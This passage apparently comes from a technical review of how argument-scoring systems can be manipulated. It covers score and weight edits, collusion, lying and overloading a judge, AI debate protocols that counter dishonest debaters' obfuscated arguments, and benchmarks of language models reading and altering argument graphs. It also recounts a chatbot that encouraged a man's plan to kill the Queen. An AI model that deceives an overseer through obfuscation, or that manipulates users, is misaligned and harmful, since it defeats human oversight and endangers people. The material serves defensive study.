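The formula probably explains why an adversary who controls only the outermost evidence appears to have little power here. If an argument has 16 attackers and 16 supporters, all with strength 0.5, both A and S are about 0.99998. They cancel out, so the argument keeps its starting score, and changes further back barely affect it. Under quadratic energy, which doesn't cap the two forces at 1, changing the first layer succeeded in 35 and 30 per cent of the graphs with three arguments to rank.

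An adversary could exploit this cancellation by adding ten weak arguments for the forgery claim and ten against it to the refund file, each with strength 0.3. The additions would look balanced, but they would remove most of the effect of the shop's confirmation. The forgery claim would return almost to its starting score of 0.7, and the refund's score would drop to about 0.25.

### Changing the weight of a link

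An adversary can also leave the scores alone and change how much one argument affects another. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025), Yin, Potyka and colleagues give each attack and support a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength it passes on. For example, a user of a film recommender could reduce the weight of the acting in a film's overall rating. If both attacks in the refund file start with weight 1, the refund fails under DF-QuAD once the weight of the confirmation's attack on the forgery claim falls to about 0.93.

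For graphs without cycles, they prove exactly which strengths a target can reach. The target is strongest when all supports are set to 1 and all attacks to 0. It is weakest when attacks on it are set to 1 and supports for it to 0, with all other supports at 1 and all other attacks at 0. It can also reach every strength in between. In the refund file, the range is 0.24 to 0.8. A defender can compute the two ends quickly, and if the threshold lies outside the range, changing the weights cannot alter the verdict.

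The limits also affect honest users. In the paper's main example, a film has a rating of 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. Most of that rating comes from the film's high starting score, and the acting, themes and writing are all weak arguments. Given the example's numbers, no choice of weights could bring the rating below about 0.77, so this user would have to contest something other than the weights.

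To find suitable weights, the program measures how sensitive the target's strength is to each weight, then changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to its effect. It stops when the target's strength is within 0.01 of the desired value. This tolerance could matter in a close case like the refund, because a search for 0.5 might stop at 0.509, where the refund still passes.

The program reached the desired strength in every test. The first set used random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments and about as many links. Yin and colleagues chose the midpoint of the target's range as the desired strength, so it was always reachable, and the average time was under 1.5 seconds for every size and formula. The second set used layered graphs with up to 65 arguments and 904 links, and the average time reached 12.5 seconds for the densest graphs. The program isn't designed to minimise the total change,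 so these results show that changing a strength is easy, but not how small the change can be. Kampik and colleagues also used only synthetic graphs, because they found no public collection of real ones.

### Which argument has the most influence

A defender with limited time needs to know which scores to check first. *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* (2023) measures an argument's influence under DF-QuAD by how sensitive the target's strength is to a tiny change in that argument's starting score. Another measure is how much removing the argument changes the target's strength. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding the argument over every order in which the arguments could be added. In the refund file, the most influential argument depends on which measure is used.

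| Influence on the refund under DF-QuAD | Confirmation | Forgery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to its starting score | +0.56 | −0.40 |
| Difference its presence makes | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Shapley value | +0.14 | −0.42 |

The confirmation's Shapley value is low because it has no effect if it is added before the forgery claim, when it has nothing to defeat. If it is added afterwards, it contributes 0.28, so the average is 0.14. A defender who used Shapley values would concentrate on the forgery claim, even though a smaller change to the confirmation's score would lose the refund. Sensitivity is the better guide for defending against small changes in scores, and removal for defending against deletions.

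*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) extends all three measures to the gap between two targets' scores. Their example is a program that identifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. Horses eat plants too, so the stripes explain why the program answers "zebra" rather than "horse". An adversary who wanted the program to answer "horse" would therefore start with the stripes. Yin and colleagues prove that the removal measure always correctly predicts whether deleting an argument will widen or narrow the gap, while the other two can get the direction wrong.

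Even the removal measure can mislead if the defender checks one argument at a time. With two confirmations in the refund file, deleting either one leaves the refund at 0.52, but deleting both drops it to 0.24. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives a more surprising example under quadratic energy, in which deleting either of two arguments strengthens the target but deleting both weakens it. Someone who tested each deletion separately would conclude that neither could hurt the target. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure the influence of whole sets, such as all the arguments from one participant, which would suit a defender who suspects a particular person.

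### Finding out what reversed a verdict

After a verdict has changed, an investigator may have a list of edits and want to know which ones were responsible. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* defines three kinds of explanation for a change in the ranking of two arguments, based on the arguments that someone added, removed or rescored:

- A set of changes is sufficient if making only those changes alters the ranking.
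- A sufficient set is counterfactual if undoing it, while keeping all the other changes, restores the original ranking.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest sufficient set that shares at least one change with every sufficient set.

Suppose that overnight the confirmation's starting score fell from 0.5 to 0.45 and the forgery claim's rose from 0.7 to 0.76. The refund's strength is now about 0.466, below the threshold of 0.5. Either change alone would have been sufficient to put it there. If the investigator restores only the confirmation's score, the refund's strength rises to 0.496, and if they restore only the forgery claim's score, it rises to 0.492, both still below the threshold. The two changes together are therefore the only counterfactual explanation, and they are also the necessary explanation.

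When two edits are each enough to overturn a verdict, undoing only one can leave the verdict overturned, so an investigator who undoes one edit at a time might clear both. Two manipulators could hide their edits this way, as could one who makes a redundant edit. Testing each edit alone on the original graph would expose them, but the system must keep a copy of that graph.

### Telling a correction from a manipulation

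Most of these methods are meant to help people contest a verdict, like Freedman and colleagues' user, who corrected a wrong verdict by lowering a fallacious argument's score. But a manipulator can use the same computation just as well. It requires the graph, the formula, the scores it may change and the desired result, and none of these indicates whether the new scores are accurate. Lowering the confirmation from 0.5 to 0.46 may be a fair correction if the shop's employee barely looked at the receipt, but it is manipulation if the shop just wants to keep the money.

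To tell an honest correction from a manipulation, a defender needs information from outside the graph. The most useful is probably a reason for the new score that someone can check without knowing the verdict. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a reviewer could read the argument and the alleged fallacy, then rate the argument again without seeing the threshold or the other scores. The reviewer's rating should support an honest correction, because the correction is based on a mistake in the argument. A manipulator picks a score to produce the desired verdict, so an independent reviewer has no particular reason to arrive at the same number.

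The system could also require people to propose a new score before it shows them the effect. This would make manipulation harder, but it would also make the explanations much less useful, since a rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the outcome. As a compromise, the system could tell applicants which argument mattered most and what evidence could affect it, but not the exact score they need.

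The size of a change is weaker evidence of manipulation. A new score just past the threshold is suspicious, especially if this happens repeatedly, but a manipulator can easily change a score by more than necessary, and an honest correction can be small.

A designer can also use the search defensively, before anyone contests a verdict. Kampik and colleagues' list of changeable scores can represent what each person can influence, so the designer can run the search separately for the customer, the employee who confirms receipts and an outsider who submits documents. In the original refund file, the employee could reverse the verdict with a change of 0.036. The designer might then ask for a second confirmation from someone else. With that added, no change to the first employee's score could reverse the verdict.

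## Formal models of lying, withholding and exhausting the judge

Someone who can't edit the argument graph or its scores may still take part in the debate that supplies its arguments. They can then change the verdict by staying silent, lying, or making an argument too complicated for anyone to check in time.

### Choosing what to reveal

Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study disputes between two players who each hold private arguments. The players take turns adding arguments to a shared graph and can't withdraw them. Each turn must change the verdict in that player's favour, and a player who can't do this loses.

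Under these rules, an arguer can do worse by revealing more. In one example, the police have found a murder suspect's ID card near the scene, and he says that someone stole it. The prosecutor says that only the suspect was near the scene, and he replies that he was at "facility A" at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor could make this point only because the suspect had mentioned the facility.

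A persuader can make the same mistake. Devereux and Reed, in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*, describe a game in which the persuader can rebut the listener's objection with either of two arguments. The persuader picks one that also attacks the proposal in the listener's graph. The listener challenges this argument, the persuader defends it successfully, and the listener now has a good reason to reject the proposal. Devereux and Reed therefore define the minimum a persuader must know about the listener's arguments to tell whether and how they can win. This measures the information a manipulator needs instead of the number of edits, and a system that publishes its whole graph reveals that information.

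Choosing a move is computationally hard even for players who know all their own arguments. Governatori and colleagues prove that, under the grounded semantics, deciding whether some selection of private arguments will change the verdict is NP-complete. The proof is again a reduction from 3SAT, but here the player sets each variable to true or false by choosing which statement to reveal.

### Representatives who lose on purpose

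People often argue through a representative whose interests differ from theirs. Governatori and colleagues consider two kinds of corruption. In collusion, a representative deliberately lets the other side win. In espionage, a player learns the opponent's private arguments.

One of their examples of collusion would look like this in a refund dispute. If both sides play honestly, the exchange has four steps:

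1. The customer asks for the refund.
2. The shop's representative says that the receipt is forged.
3. The customer says that an employee confirmed it.
4. The representative says that this employee was away that day.

The customer has no answer, so the shop wins. Now suppose the customer has bribed the representative. In step 2, the representative adds that all the staff were at work that day. This harmless-looking statement defeats the argument from step 4 in advance. Once the customer mentions the confirmation, the representative has nothing useful left to say and appears to have lost fairly.

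An auditor could catch this with a rule against superfluous arguments, since the remark about the staff did not help the shop. Governatori and colleagues show that such a rule never hurts an honest player, who always has a move without superfluous arguments that does at least as well. But a rule that players must use as few arguments as possible would be unfair, because a single argument sometimes loses when two would have won.

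However, no set of fair rules can expose all collusion. In some games a player has two reasonable moves, one that wins and one that loses. A rule against either could cost an honest player the game, so a corrupt representative can choose the losing move and blame bad luck.

Governatori and colleagues therefore fall back on an idea from research on elections, that cheating may be too hard to plan. They call a game resistant to collusion if rigging it to look honest is harder than playing it honestly. The table covers collusion in favour of the player who wants the target accepted, in games whose only rule is that players must move if they can.

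| Standard for accepting the target | Choosing an honest move | Planning a rigged game | Resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | NP-complete | second level | yes |
| Preferred, credulous | NP-complete | third level | yes |
| Preferred, sceptical | third level | third level | no |
| Stable, credulous | NP-complete | third level | yes |
| Stable, sceptical | second level | second level | no |

Sceptical acceptance offers less protection here, even though it seems the more cautious standard, because honest play is already so hard that planning a fraud adds little difficulty. Under stable semantics, banning superfluous arguments restores resistance. Espionage is harder to exploit than collusion. Finding a strategy that beats every possible reply is PSPACE-complete under all these standards, even for a player who knows all the opponent's arguments.

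Like the earlier hardness results, these results give little protection in small disputes. If each side has ten private arguments, a computer has only about a million combinations of revealed arguments to search.

The naive semantics, which accepts every conflict-free set that no larger conflict-free set contains, rules out corruption, at least for simple standards such as credulous and sceptical acceptance. The outcome depends only on which arguments the players hold, provided that they speak whenever they can. But this semantics ignores the direction of attacks. In the refund file it allows {b} as well as {c, t}, as though the forgery claim rebutted the shop's confirmation. That seems a serious drawback, even if the semantics keeps representatives honest.

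### Overloading the judge

Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation* describes a way to manipulate without staying silent or lying outright. The parties are programs that exchange logical formulas, and one party attacks a formula by presenting others that together contradict it. Before accepting the attack, the receiving program has to check that the contradiction is real and that the attacking formulas don't contradict each other.

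In first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" objects, no procedure can complete these checks in every case. Programs therefore stop at a time or memory limit and apply a default. In 2010, Kuipers and Denzinger pointed out that a manipulator can exploit this by adding needless complexity until the check reaches the limit.

If the default is to accept, a bogus objection gets into the graph and can defeat the target. If the default is to reject, the program also rejects complicated valid arguments, and Denzinger warns that it becomes more and more isolated from the others. In 2017, he and Kuipers combined these moves into a strategy called Exhaust and Protract, which changed the result in their example of a group decision.

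It is hard to prove that someone did this deliberately, because some honest arguments are complicated too. A judge could make speakers supply the proofs, but this would solve only half of the problem. If some formulas contradict a claim, a finite proof of the contradiction exists, and the judge only has to check its steps. But no general method can prove that a set of formulas is free of contradictions. A manipulator could therefore hide a contradiction in their premises and validly derive any conclusion from them.

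### Overloading the honest opponent

A similar problem affects debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human decides who won. One system breaks its case into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the human to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Barnes to explain how a dishonest debater can win with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. To expose the lie, the honest debater has to pick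 the right range, then the right part of that range, and so on. If it guesses, its chance of finding the flaw after ten rounds is about one in ten billion.

Kuipers and Denzinger's manipulator exhausts the judge. In this model, the judge's final question is easy, but the honest opponent can't do the work required. In both cases, producing a flawed argument takes much less effort than finding the flaw.

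Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find it. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice is rewarded if she correctly predicts whether Bob's previous estimate was too high or too low compared with his new ones. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses by the same amount.
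4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice has to choose one, which is probably true. If it is, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way again, his next error is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

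The paper proves that Alice can secure a certain minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful, if she is honest, can answer every subclaim and breaks the question down in a "stable" way. It also proves that if Alice often gives wrong answers, some Bob can hold her average reward below that minimum, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can settle the subclaims. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce an Alice who is nearly always correct.

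Bob's workload is comparable to Alice's only if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his workload contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train one. Because the guarantees are about average rewards, the wrong side can still win a particular debate.

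*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees. It also returns to a stronger standard from earlier work, which requires a debater's best strategy to stay the best whatever the opponent does.

### Stability and the smallest change

Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

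This is mathematically related to a minimal-change condition. Suppose the conclusion changes only if at least k of the q subclaims are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of errors is at most qε, so the probability of k or more errors is at most qε/k. Therefore ρ is at most q/k, and a large k relative to q guarantees good stability.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose a shop's decision to give a refund depends on three subclaims: the receipt is genuine, the return period is still open and the goods are unused. All three are true. The table compares four rules the shop could use. The distance is the number of subclaims someone has to reverse to change the verdict.

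| Rule for granting the refund | Distance to change | ρ | Highest risk of a wrong verdict if each subclaim has a 5% risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the receipt matters | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| All three must be true | 1 | 3 | 15% |
| At least two must be true | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| At least one must be true | 3 | 1 | 5% |

The rules in the first and last rows have distances of 1 and 3 but the same stability, because stability allows errors to coincide. If one corrupted record makes all three subclaims wrong, requiring three errors gives no extra protection. The first two rules have the same distance but different stability, because errors can change the verdict in three separate ways under the second rule.

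Stability is therefore a condition on small changes in general, not on the smallest change that reverses the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a limit on "fractional block sensitivity", which adds up the sets of subclaims that could reverse the conclusion and gives less weight to sets that overlap. It therefore resembles Prakken's count of defeat points more than it resembles the distance to change. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

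A mathematical proof with a hundred necessary steps has a ρ of 100. If Alice has only arguments like this, Bob can make the protocol reject a true claim by expressing a little doubt about every step. Denzinger described the same drawback of rejecting whatever a program can't check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

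### Signs of lying and hiding

A system could try to detect dishonesty instead of using rules that make it unprofitable. Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, simulated group debates in which each user held a private graph of attacks and supports. Users lied if they stated an attack or support that wasn't in their own graph, and hid something if they passed when an honest contribution would have changed the target's score.

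Kontarinis and Toni measured how often users contributed instead of passing, how consistently their contributions moved the score in one direction, and how well those contributions fitted any of several known viewpoints. They predicted that liars would be unusually active and one-sided and would fit no viewpoint well, while hiders would be unusually inactive and one-sided.

They ran 100,000 debates with 12 users each. Each of three viewpoints had an honest user, one who could lie, one who could hide and one who could do both. The program flagged users who met all the conditions for lying or hiding, and the table compares the flagged users with those who actually lied or hid more than average.

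| | Lying | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users who really did it more than average | 69% | 52% |
| Above-average offenders whom the program flagged | 41% | 54% |
| Other users whom the program wrongly flagged | 9% | 24% |

About a third of all users were above-average offenders in each category, so a flag is informative, especially for lying, but it is far too weak to justify excluding anyone. An honest person with an unusual opinion also fits no known viewpoint. The simulated liars didn't try to avoid detection, but a liar who knows about the test could pass occasionally and concede a few small points.

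Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, focus on the listener. They add each party's beliefs to a scored argument graph. A speaker lies by asserting something they disbelieve, and bluffs by asserting something they neither believe nor disbelieve. Successful manipulation, which may involve no false statement at all, has to meet three conditions:

- Belief change: the strength of an argument, as the listener sees it, crosses a threshold.
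- Intent: the speaker means the listener to end up with the new belief.
- Concealment: the listener accepts every link in a chain from the speaker's statement to the conclusion, but doesn't connect the two directly.

They apply this to the real case of a man who was sentenced to prison for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him. He told the chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose, and it called the idea wise. When he asked why, it answered that he was well trained. In the model, where the threshold is 0.3, the strength of his belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the praise, drops to 0.4 when he questions it, and returns to 0.8 after the answer.

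However, the modellers had to assume that the chatbot disbelieved its own praise and intended the effect. Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs aren't observable, so their method can confirm manipulation only after someone has supplied the beliefs. Their definition of concealment also seems too broad. For example, an honest customer might say that the shop confirmed the receipt. The judge may see that this defeats the forgery claim, and that the forgery claim attacks the refund, but not record a direct link from the confirmation to the refund. That missing link counts as concealment, and the customer does intend to change the judge's mind.

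### Opponents who change their story

A manipulator can also switch between accusations that contradict each other. In an example from *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, by Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr Green says he saw her leave by the east exit at the same time. Mrs White can refute Mustard by saying that he and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening. Plum can refute Green by saying that Green and White were with him in the study.

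Scarlett can answer either accusation but not both, because White and Plum contradict each other. No admissible set therefore contains her denial, so it isn't even credulously accepted under the preferred semantics. This seems unfair, since her accusers contradict each other too. Her denial is still what Andrews and colleagues call "tenable", meaning that its defender can answer every consistent line of attack, even if different attacks need different answers.

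Static tenability, the simplest version, considers only one attack and one reply. In the other two versions, the debate continues, and neither side can take back a statement or contradict itself. Under strong tenability, only the defender has to answer objections to their earlier statements, so an opponent can make an accusation, ignore the rebuttal and move on to another accusation. Ordinary tenability requires both sides to defend what they have said. Checking static tenability is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and checking the other two is PSPACE-complete.

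Limits on how much each side can say at once may change the result. Andrews and colleagues give an example in which the opponent can defeat a claim only by presenting two arguments together. If each side may add just one argument per turn, the opponent gets stuck defending the first and the claim survives. A designer who introduced this limit to keep manipulators from overwhelming the judge would also protect some claims that should fail. Under strong tenability, the limit never changes who can win.

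Tenability doesn't protect a claim from a single objection that nobody can answer. It also assumes the whole graph is known, but real opponents often have private arguments. To apply tenability to a debate in ordinary prose, a system first has to detect that the west exit and the east exit can't both be right.

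## Tests of how well language models read and alter argument structures

A language model that builds an argument graph from text may miss a conflict or add one that isn't in the text. Any measurement of the smallest change that alters the conclusion then applies to the wrong graph, even if the solver is exact.

### Finding arguments and links

To build a graph from prose, a model first marks the passages that state arguments, then decides for each pair whether one supports the other, attacks it or is unrelated to it. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, trained models for both steps. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1, or 100 per cent.

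For the first step, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on student essays scored 94 per cent when each word was counted separately, but 87 per cent when it had to find the exact beginning and end of each argument. In the refund file, if the model merges two employees' confirmations into one argument, the graph has one attack on the forgery claim instead of two, so an adversary who can only delete attacks appears to need one edit instead of two.

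For the second step, they used short texts in which people had already marked the arguments. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.81, and ModernBERT, a far smaller model, had 0.79. Errors from the first step would add to the errors here. The original refund file has three arguments and therefore six ordered pairs. If a model labelled each pair correctly 81 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole graph right only 28 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, because F1 isn't the same as accuracy.

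Longer documents are harder because almost all pairs of arguments in them are unrelated, compared with about 40 per cent in this test. For example, a document with 40 arguments and 40 true links has 1,520 ordered pairs without a link. A model that wrongly links 5 per cent of those pairs adds 76 false links, nearly twice the number of true ones. Cakar and Kristensson's program can limit its comparisons to arguments in nearby sections, which avoids many of these errors, but it then misses the link between an objection and a reply that appears far from it.

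### How consistently models score and rank arguments

In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested how far six language models agree when judging 300 debates written by other language models. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. When they read a whole debate and ranked its arguments, two judges disagreed on the order of about a third of all pairs of arguments. Random rankings would disagree on half.

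The judges then answered a narrower question, how strongly one argument attacks another, for every ordered pair of arguments. A fixed formula turned each judge's answers into a ranking, and the share of pairs that judges ranked in opposite orders fell to 19 per cent. In one debate about police searches, five judges ranked the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th when they read the whole debate. The formula ranked it first or second for all six judges.

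So models answer narrow questions more consistently, though the six models could also share the same mistakes. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, however, some models found at least a slight attack in 50 to 65 per cent of ordered pairs of arguments, and others in 95 to 98 per cent. The six graphs still looked different when Misra and colleagues kept only attacks scored above 0.6.

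A cutoff like this could decide the refund. If one judge model scores the confirmation's attack on the forgery claim at 0.62, the attack enters the graph and the customer gets the refund, but if another scores it at 0.58, the attack is left out and the refund is denied. The distance to change therefore depends on the judge model as well as the file. A cautious designer could build a graph with each of several judges and report the smallest distance.

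Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models follow a formal semantics without seeing the argument graph. They took debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and the website Debatepedia, removed the labels showing which arguments attack or support which, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments by strength. They then applied QuAD, a scoring formula related to DF-QuAD, to the human-made graphs and compared its rankings with the models'.

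With a plain prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.11 on both datasets, Debatepedia and a play, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step analysis raised it to 0.46 on Debatepedia and 0.35 on the play. The models did better on the play's last act (11 arguments) than on the first two (39 and 33). An argument's length and position also biased the rankings, and a manipulator can change both without changing what the argument claims.

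These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. A low correlation also doesn't always mean that a model made a mistake. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same starting score, so the formula ignored each argument's own quality, which a sensible judge might consider.

### A test on real discussions

On the ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" if a reply changes their mind. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Have You Been Convinced?*, tried to predict these awards from argument graphs. Their system, which they described in October 2026, works in seven steps:

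1. A Qwen model splits the discussion into clauses.
2. For each clause, a program selects up to 15 later clauses that might respond to it, based on similar meaning or closeness in the text.
3. GPT-OSS-20B labels each selected clause as supporting, attacking or unrelated. It does this twice, and a third run settles any disagreement.
4. The program joins the links into a graph around the poster's main claim.
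5. It gives each clause a starting strength. The researchers tried equal strengths, relevance to the main claim, position in the graph, and a mixture of relevance and position.
6. A formula passes support and attack along the links until the strengths settle. Attacks count three times as much as supports, because supports are far more common.
7. If the main claim's strength has changed by at least a set threshold, the system predicts that the poster changed their mind.

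The final dataset had 384 discussions, of which 202 ended in a delta. The average graph had 64 clauses and 125 links. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.3. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random discussion with a delta above a random discussion without one, so chance is 0.5. The last row follows from the share of discussions with a delta.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
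| Graph, equal starting strengths | 55% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Graph, vote of all four versions | 50% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Simple statistical model using four counts | 54% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B reading the discussion | 49% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B reading the discussion | 47% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Always predicting a change of mind | 53% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Bhargava and colleagues conclude that their system moderately outperforms the simpler methods, but this seems overstated. The statistical model, which uses features such as the number of direct attacks on the main claim, has a higher AUC than any version of the system, and always predicting a change of mind gives a higher F1.

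They also tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. At low thresholds, the system predicted far too many changes of mind. For most versions, the share of positive predictions matched the true share at a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. Above that range, the system increasingly predicted no change, and F1 fell. The version with equal starting strengths was the most stable, while those using relevance, the mixture or the vote got much worse beyond 0.5.

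The formula helps explain this. With equal starting strengths of 1, the main claim settles at 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.2)), where x is 0.1 plus the total support minus three times the total attack. The system therefore predicts a change of mind whenever support minus tripled attack is no higher than a certain level:

| Threshold | Highest balance that counts as a change of mind |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 |
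| 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | −0.38 |

At 0.3, a discussion with perfectly balanced support and attack already counts as a change of mind. At 0.5, it doesn't.

Bhargava and colleagues found two failures that stop attacks from reaching the main claim. In one, large numbers of supporting clauses outweigh the attacks. A clause with no supporters or attackers of its own has a final strength of 0.62. If ten such clauses support the main claim, adding three that attack it lowers its strength only from 1.00 to 0.97, but adding a fourth lowers it to almost 0. The distance to change is therefore four new attacking clauses, and a monitor would get almost no warning from the first three. Someone who wants to protect a claim can raise this distance by adding more supporting clauses, however bad, because this version of the system gives every clause the same starting strength.

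The other failure is that attacks weaken along long chains. If an adversary defeats one of the ten supporting clauses instead of attacking the main claim, total support falls from 6.2 to about 5.6, and the main claim still ends with a value of almost exactly 1.

Another problem with the prediction rule is that it counts any large change in the main claim's strength as a change of mind, even an increase. If a claim starts at 0.4 and ends at 1 because everyone agrees with it, the system predicts that the poster changed their mind. This error can't happen when every clause starts at 1, but it may partly explain why the other versions did no better than chance.

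These results can't show how accurate the graphs were. The researchers checked only samples of the output by hand, and people may change their minds for reasons that no argument graph captures. Misra and colleagues likewise found that their structural scores didn't correlate with how convincing people found the arguments.

### One sentence can change several links

Even if a model read the text perfectly, edits to the graph wouldn't be equivalent to edits to the text. Suppose the forgery claim in the refund file says, "The shop never issued this receipt," and three people contradict it. The accuser then rewords the claim to "The shop issued this receipt, but the customer changed the price on it."

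| Confirmation | Contradicts the original claim | Contradicts the reworded claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I printed this receipt" | yes | no |
| "The till log contains this receipt number" | yes | no |
| "I saw the cashier hand it over" | yes | no |

An adversary who can only delete attacks from the original graph has to delete three to defeat the refund, but rewording one sentence in the text removes all three. The accuser can do this without access to the shop's records, because the sentence is their own. If the rules let the accuser add new objections to the refund, the distance would be 1 anyway. The danger is greatest in a system that stops accepting new arguments but still lets people correct their wording.

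If rewording one sentence can alter at most m links, an adversary must reword at least d/m sentences to change a verdict at distance d. With three confirmations, the file has five arguments, and the forgery claim can have up to eight links with the other four, so m can be as high as 8. A distance of 3 then guarantees only that the adversary must reword at least one sentence.

This limit holds only if each sentence is a single argument and the model judges each pair separately, as Cakar and Kristensson's classifier does. The prompts in the ChangeMyView study also include up to two sentences on either side of a clause, so rewording one sentence can affect its neighbours' links. If a model reads the whole file at once, one sentence could affect any link.

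The graph can also make a change look easier than it is. If the same confirmation appears in an email, a log entry and a handwritten note, a model may merge them into one argument. Deleting one attack in the graph then requires changing three passages in the text.

### Searching for a small decisive change

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark of 1,440 problems that measures how well language models find such changes when the argument structure is already explicit. Each problem contains a small theory made of premises, rules and preferences. The rules are either strict, with no exceptions, or defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but can have exceptions. A reasoning engine builds the arguments and computes which claims to accept, usually under the grounded semantics.

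In the counter-argument task, the theory supports a claim, and the model has to make the engine reject that claim and accept its opposite. The model can:

- add a defeasible rule
- rank one premise or defeasible rule above another
- add the opposite of an existing premise that is open to challenge

It can't add other premises or facts that nobody may challenge. A second version of the task uses the same theories but also allows new strict rules.

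The engine applies the model's changes and recomputes the result. Any permitted answer within the size limit passes if it works and doesn't make the engine accept both a claim and its opposite. Deveci and colleagues compared the stored results of 11,400 theory evaluations with those from an independent engine, and all of them matched.

Each problem also has a recorded minimum, which is the fewest changes used by any working answer in a set of candidates. A smaller solution may exist outside that set, so the recorded minimum is an upper limit on the distance to change under the permitted edits. Recorded minimums range from 3 to 6 without strict rules and from 2 to 5 with them. An answer automatically fails if it uses more than twice the recorded minimum.

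One of the published solutions has a structure that is easy to restate as a refund dispute. Suppose a defeasible rule says that a confirmed receipt is normally genuine, and a strict rule says that a genuine receipt earns a refund. The file also mentions that the customer paid in cash. The model adds two strict rules:

1. Anyone who paid in cash gets no refund.
2. If the customer paid in cash, the rule that confirmed receipts are normally genuine doesn't apply.

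With only the first rule, the engine would accept both "refund" and "no refund", so the answer would fail. The second rule removes the support for the refund. A human reader would ask why cash matters, but the engine checks only whether the changes work. Success on ArgGYM therefore shows that a model can find a manipulation that is formally sufficient but not necessarily believable.

The table gives the share of problems each model solved. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

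| Model | All twelve tasks | Counter-argument, no new strict rules | Counter-argument, strict rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 82.4% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 62.9% | 57.5% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 45.0% | 34.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra-high effort | 39.2% | 42.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 28.4% | 25.8% | 50.8% |
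| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, thinking on | 31.7% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

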